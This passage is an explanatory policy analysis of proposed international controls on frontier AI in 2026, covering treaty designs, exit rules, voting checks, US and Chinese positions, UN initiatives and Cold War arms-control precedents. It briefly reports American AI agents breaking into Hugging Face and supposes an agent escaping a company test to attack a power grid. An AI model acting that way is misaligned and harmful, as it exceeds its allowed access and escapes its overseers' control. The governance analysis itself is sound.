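The treaty inspectorate would have an unusual power to bind states without their consent. The Council could amend the treaty for everyone whenever its members agreed, while other states could only make recommendations. The United States and China would never have to accept an amendment they disliked, but Kenya, for example, could join under one set of limits and later have to follow another that it had no vote on. EU members sometimes have to obey laws they opposed, but they take part in the vote.

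Certification scores better in the table than its result in the scenario suggests, because the table rates it only for the civilian AI it was meant to cover. How well its penalty works depends on which country loses the certificate. A small exporting country could hardly do without the certified market. If the United States lost its certificate, every other country would have to choose between American AI and trade with the remaining members, and many might choose American AI. The rule that makes each country enforce the bans would then split the system instead of isolating the violator.

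Certification's score for independent decision is also a little high. A board that included outside experts and states without frontier developers would be less one-sided than a council of two rivals. It would still be less impartial than a court, because a government with a good case could lose if it had few allies on the board.

It was hard to decide whether control inside the joint project should count as a power to stop a state. The project's managers could switch off a run on its own machines in minutes, but they would have no special power over an army's separate data centre. The project would therefore still need inspectors and penalties from another design. Governments could combine the designs, for instance by using the inspectorate for military and civilian training runs and certification for the wider AI industry.

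### When should the limits end?

Governments may be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits can end. In a paper from July 2026, Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules cover a state that wants to leave early.

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a limit on training, and that the main cost of breaking it is a damaged reputation. The limit would rise in steps as AI became safer to develop, so the signatories need a test for each step. A good test would track the real danger, leave governments some freedom, give a clear answer and resemble something that has worked before. Finke ranks these aims in that order, and they conflict:

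- A fixed date gives a clear answer but has no connection with whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limits to end may also spend the waiting time preparing to race.
- Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but experts may not agree on how much is enough.
- A period without AI accidents is easy to check. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose, and a quiet period under the limits wouldn't show that AI would be safe without them.

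Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members would have time to respond. The period would be shorter than the notice required by roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

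Four months' notice seems reasonable compared with the military run in the scenario. A state that gave honest notice could start training after four months and finish two months later, which would give its rivals six months to prepare. A longer notice period would give them more time but might tempt a worried government to cheat instead of announcing its withdrawal. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But if a powerful state left anyway, the others would have no more recourse than they have for any other breach.

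The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter rule, under which a state at war stays bound until the war ends. A similar rule could be valuable for AI, since governments are probably most tempted to abandon limits during a war. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty.

The draft treaty's limits could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. The conditions for lifting them might also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. The United States or China could keep the limits in place for everyone by refusing to change them, whereas under Finke's plan a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse to extend them after five years.

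### Who would oversee the overseer?

An organisation strong enough to stop a great power's army could also do serious harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty, concedes that governments could misuse its controls on data centres and researchers. These controls could include interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. The institute estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so close monitoring might affect fairly few people at first. But the technical body could widen the definition of restricted research, and the institute admits that the draft's definition of AI may already be too broad.

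The institute replies that having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control a superintelligence. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks such a system is close and would obey its owners. It is a less convincing defence of every power in the draft treaty, since governments could choose one with fewer powers.

States could capture the organisation as well. Under the draft, the technical body would pass all its information unfiltered to the United States and China, so both could learn much about other countries' industries. Trager and colleagues prefer national inspectors partly because they worry that states might use inspections to obtain a laboratory's technology. Companies would also have influence. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for looser limits, whatever those conditions were meant to achieve.

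Voting rules are one possible check, but a rule strict enough to block unjustified penalties can also block justified ones. Suppose nine countries vote on a penalty and the accused has no vote. Each has a 90% chance of supporting a justified penalty and a 30% chance of supporting an unjustified one. If all nine have to agree, unjustified penalties almost never pass, but justified ones pass only 39% of the time. If six votes are enough, justified penalties pass 99% of the time and unjustified ones about 2.5%.

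The calculation that makes six votes out of nine look like a much better rule assumes that countries vote independently, and allies often don't. If six of the nine depended on the United States for chips or defence, Washington could decide most cases alone. A rule that required some votes from each rival group would prevent this, but it would also give each group a veto.

A narrow mandate is another check. The organisation might have authority only over training runs above a fixed size, not over what people do with smaller models. This would protect ordinary researchers and make abuse easier to recognise. As algorithms improved, though, the organisation would need either new powers or permission to change the limit itself. The draft lets the Director-General tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

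Expiry dates, such as the five-year term in Finke's plan, would force governments to defend the organisation's powers periodically. They would also give every member a chance to demand favours in return for renewal. An organisation that had already helped two great powers control the world's chips might be hard to close, because expiry would end its legal authority but leave those two countries in control of the supply.

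None of these checks gives an accused state a hearing before someone neutral. Governments could add a court with judges from countries outside the Council, and let urgent orders take effect while the court considered them. If it ruled within 30 days, it could reverse a mistaken shutdown before it did too much damage. The court would still need the Council's members to carry out its judgments, including any against one of them.

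## Would the United States and China accept it?

None of the five designs can cover the most advanced state AI programmes unless the United States and China consent. In late 2026 neither government is offering to do so. President Trump rejects international regulation of AI outright. China says it wants an international AI body, but its proposals emphasise sovereignty and cooperation more than inspection. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but there is no way to check that they keep either promise.

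### The American position

At a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). SI, short for "superintelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

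Trump's officials say much the same. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month Trump also wanted American companies to keep up their pace so the country would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

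The main argument for this policy comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who says, according to AsiaOne, that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a treaty that let China catch up would make Americans less safe. But the argument depends on American developers being able to control what they build, and American AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

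The administration does cooperate with countries it chooses. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom but not China, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

Even close allies need American permission to examine American models. The US government blocked British testing of them until October 2026, even though Britain's AI Security Institute can't order a company to change anything. An inspectorate that could order changes and employed Chinese staff would presumably meet much more resistance.

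Some American politicians want far stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A pause at home would remove one reason to refuse foreign inspection, but it wouldn't amount to consent. A president would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed, and the United States still hasn't ratified it.

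### The Chinese position

China has supported international AI governance for several years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 backed UN discussions about an institution to govern AI. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters (2025).

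China risks little by supporting an international oversight body while the United States opposes any such body. Nobody will know how much oversight China would accept until someone proposes inspections that have a real chance of going ahead.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a hint of China's position in September, when he explained what China means by a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said that the two countries are equal in sovereignty and neither stands above the other, and he ruled out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". He was not talking about AI in particular, but an independent inspectorate would fit his description badly because it would stand above both governments. The draft treaty's two-member council, on which each country can veto the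 other, would fit it much better.

China has not offered to slow down either. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. This is only Trump's account of China's position. At the White House, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible. He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. This was probably partly a complaint about American chip controls.

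Some limits on AI would suit China better than others. A cap on the size of training runs would constrain American developers first, because they are ahead, and could give Chinese developers time to catch up. A cap on the number of chips each country may own, set at current levels, would preserve the American advantage. American negotiators would have the opposite preferences, so the two governments could agree that AI needs limits but disagree about what to limit.

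### What the two governments have agreed

Beijing confirmed in May that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Neither government's account of that month's summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned technology, the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

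In a written agreement reached during Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This is the Chinese wording, from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "SI" instead of "AI".

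Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two governments measured dangerous abilities the same way, they would find it easier to write a limit later.

The incident channel could be useful sooner. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered an attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, so American officials would have a strong reason to send one. They would have much less reason to report an accident inside a secret military project that nobody abroad had noticed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is also unclear which incidents are serious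 enough to report through the channel and what each side has to tell the other.

The November understandings are vaguer. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that the two thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The readout mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared shortly after the meeting.

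The understanding on military AI comes from a television interview that Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA. AsiaOne quotes three versions from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

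These promises are quite different. If a general approves an offensive and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets for a week, the first version seems to forbid it, but the third allows it because a human launched the operation. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

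In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that agreement in writing the same day.

Military competition makes even a modest promise hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target has little control over the decision, even if his approval is required.

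| Understanding | American account | Chinese account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes | Whether the two sides meet |
| Incident channel (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes | Little, unless an incident becomes public |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump's NBC interview | Absent from the readout | Nothing, since nobody has defined them |
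| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's CNBC interview | Readout mentions only human control of AI in general | Nothing without access to military systems |

None of these understandings creates any of the six powers. Either government could stop taking part at any time and lose little except goodwill. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It might produce more detailed procedures, but nothing in the Chinese list indicates that it will cover AI.

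### The Call for Control

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore" creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

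The statement is vague about verification, which probably made it easier to sign. An institution that "enables" verification might send inspectors into data centres, or it might only publish methods for national agencies to use. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution could call a meeting, but the text doesn't give it the power to stop anyone or impose a penalty.

The 22 signatories on the published list come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Some accounts include France, but the Finnish president's office lists no French signatory. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council is on that list, although other leaders can still sign the statement.

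The signatories have some leverage. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's chip-making machines, and the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market. But using that leverage against the United States would be a much bigger step than signing a statement, since most of the European signatories depend on the United States for their defence.

Some of them also disagree about what is missing. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call, yet in October her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU's AI Act, which does not cover purely military systems, was enough to deal with rogue AI.

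A few days after Virkkunen spoke, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter asking for an international body. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. The body would oversee standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), by the news agency Report. The scientists also wanted developers to start by keeping frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent supervision. They argued that voluntary commitments are not enough, and the White House accord contains only voluntary commitments.

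Their proposal may be easier to accept than a limit on training because it is narrower. A government could keep its most powerful models and still agree to contain them during tests. But checking that a military laboratory follows a containment rule would require the same access that makes other inspections difficult.

### What the UN can do without them

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibilities because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Even if the Council agreed, any permanent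 member could veto an order about AI.

The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Biometric Update, the panel called the Hugging Face breach "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. The panel can assess evidence but cannot require governments to provide it. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing its members.

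The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Singapore's proposed convention would start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. Singapore's foreign minister pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to start negotiations.

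A majority in the Assembly could open those negotiations over American objections, but it could not make the United States or China join the resulting agreement. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The military powers take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but the talks have moved very slowly. They began in Geneva in 2014 and work by consensus, so any participating state can block a result. The expert group's mandate was to report in 2026 on elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Governments would therefore still have had to negotiate a treaty even if the group had fully succeeded.

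Definitions are part of the problem. In 2022 China described the weapons it considered unacceptable as, among other things, impossible to switch off once launched, a feature few armies would want. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each target. Both governments could keep these positions and honour the loosest version of the November understanding while building many autonomous weapons.

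### Do crises change governments' minds?

Liao told VOA that he expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider. People usually cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a frightening event can have this effect. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers were close to war for 13 days. Urgent messages between their leaders sometimes took half a day to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

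The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to sign. But their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the public had worried about radioactive fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The treaty did not require either side to give up any weapons. The Soviet Union went on to build many more missiles, and the two countries did not agree to limit them until 1972. The crisis helped to produce agreements quickly, but they were fairly shallow, in the terms Downs and colleagues use.

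Even the Cuban missile crisis didn't lead to inspections in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev agreed to let the UN confirm that the missiles had left, but Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors. Soviet crews instead uncovered missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American ships and aircraft could count them. A government couldn't use a similar display to prove that it had deleted an AI model.

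The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was a far deadlier shock than the Cuban crisis, yet the plan for international control that followed it failed. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the UN in June 1946. He insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto.

The two countries also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only once international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before accepting controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

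One likely reason for the difference is that in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so the plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind. By 1962 each country could devastate the other. Another is that a direct line and a partial test ban required much less than international ownership of the nuclear industry. We can't tell from these two cases which reason mattered more.

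Some shocks make a race worse. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States put more money and effort into missiles. Some agreements were also reached without an immediate crisis. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme. The INF Treaty owed a good deal to a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the arms race.

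### The response to the incidents of 2026

So far, the response to the AI incidents of 2026 looks like a smaller version of the response in 1963. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face breach, whereas the direct line between Washington and Moscow took eight months, but they did not agree on any limit. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

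This isn't surprising, because the incidents killed nobody and came from American companies' tests rather than a confrontation between the two governments. Chinese leaders could also see them as an American failure.

On limits, the two countries are in some ways closer to the position of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946 than in 1962, because one is ahead and the other expects to catch up. They would probably also disagree about who should go first, with China asking for an end to the chip controls before it admitted inspectors and the United States wanting inspectors before it released any chips. But China would give up less by stopping than the Soviet Union would have in 1946, because the American lead in finished models is only months, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb.

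The effect of a worse incident would depend on who caused it and who suffered. If a government's own AI system did serious damage at home, its leaders might conclude that the race was dangerous whoever won, which would make a limit much easier to keep. If one country's AI crippled the other's electricity network, even by accident, the victim might want more powerful AI of its own. A large enough disaster might come too late for a treaty if copies of the model had already spread.

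Politics could change the American position even without a disaster. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said in The Straits Times that Democrats in Congress have signalled they will press for stricter controls on chip sales to China. Congress might therefore regulate American laboratories more firmly but also make China less willing to negotiate.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The nuclear test ban was ready to sign in 1963 partly because diplomats and scientists had spent five years arguing about its details. Nobody has done comparable official work on an AI limit, so if an accident frightened both leaders next year, they would have little to sign except another agreement to hold talks.
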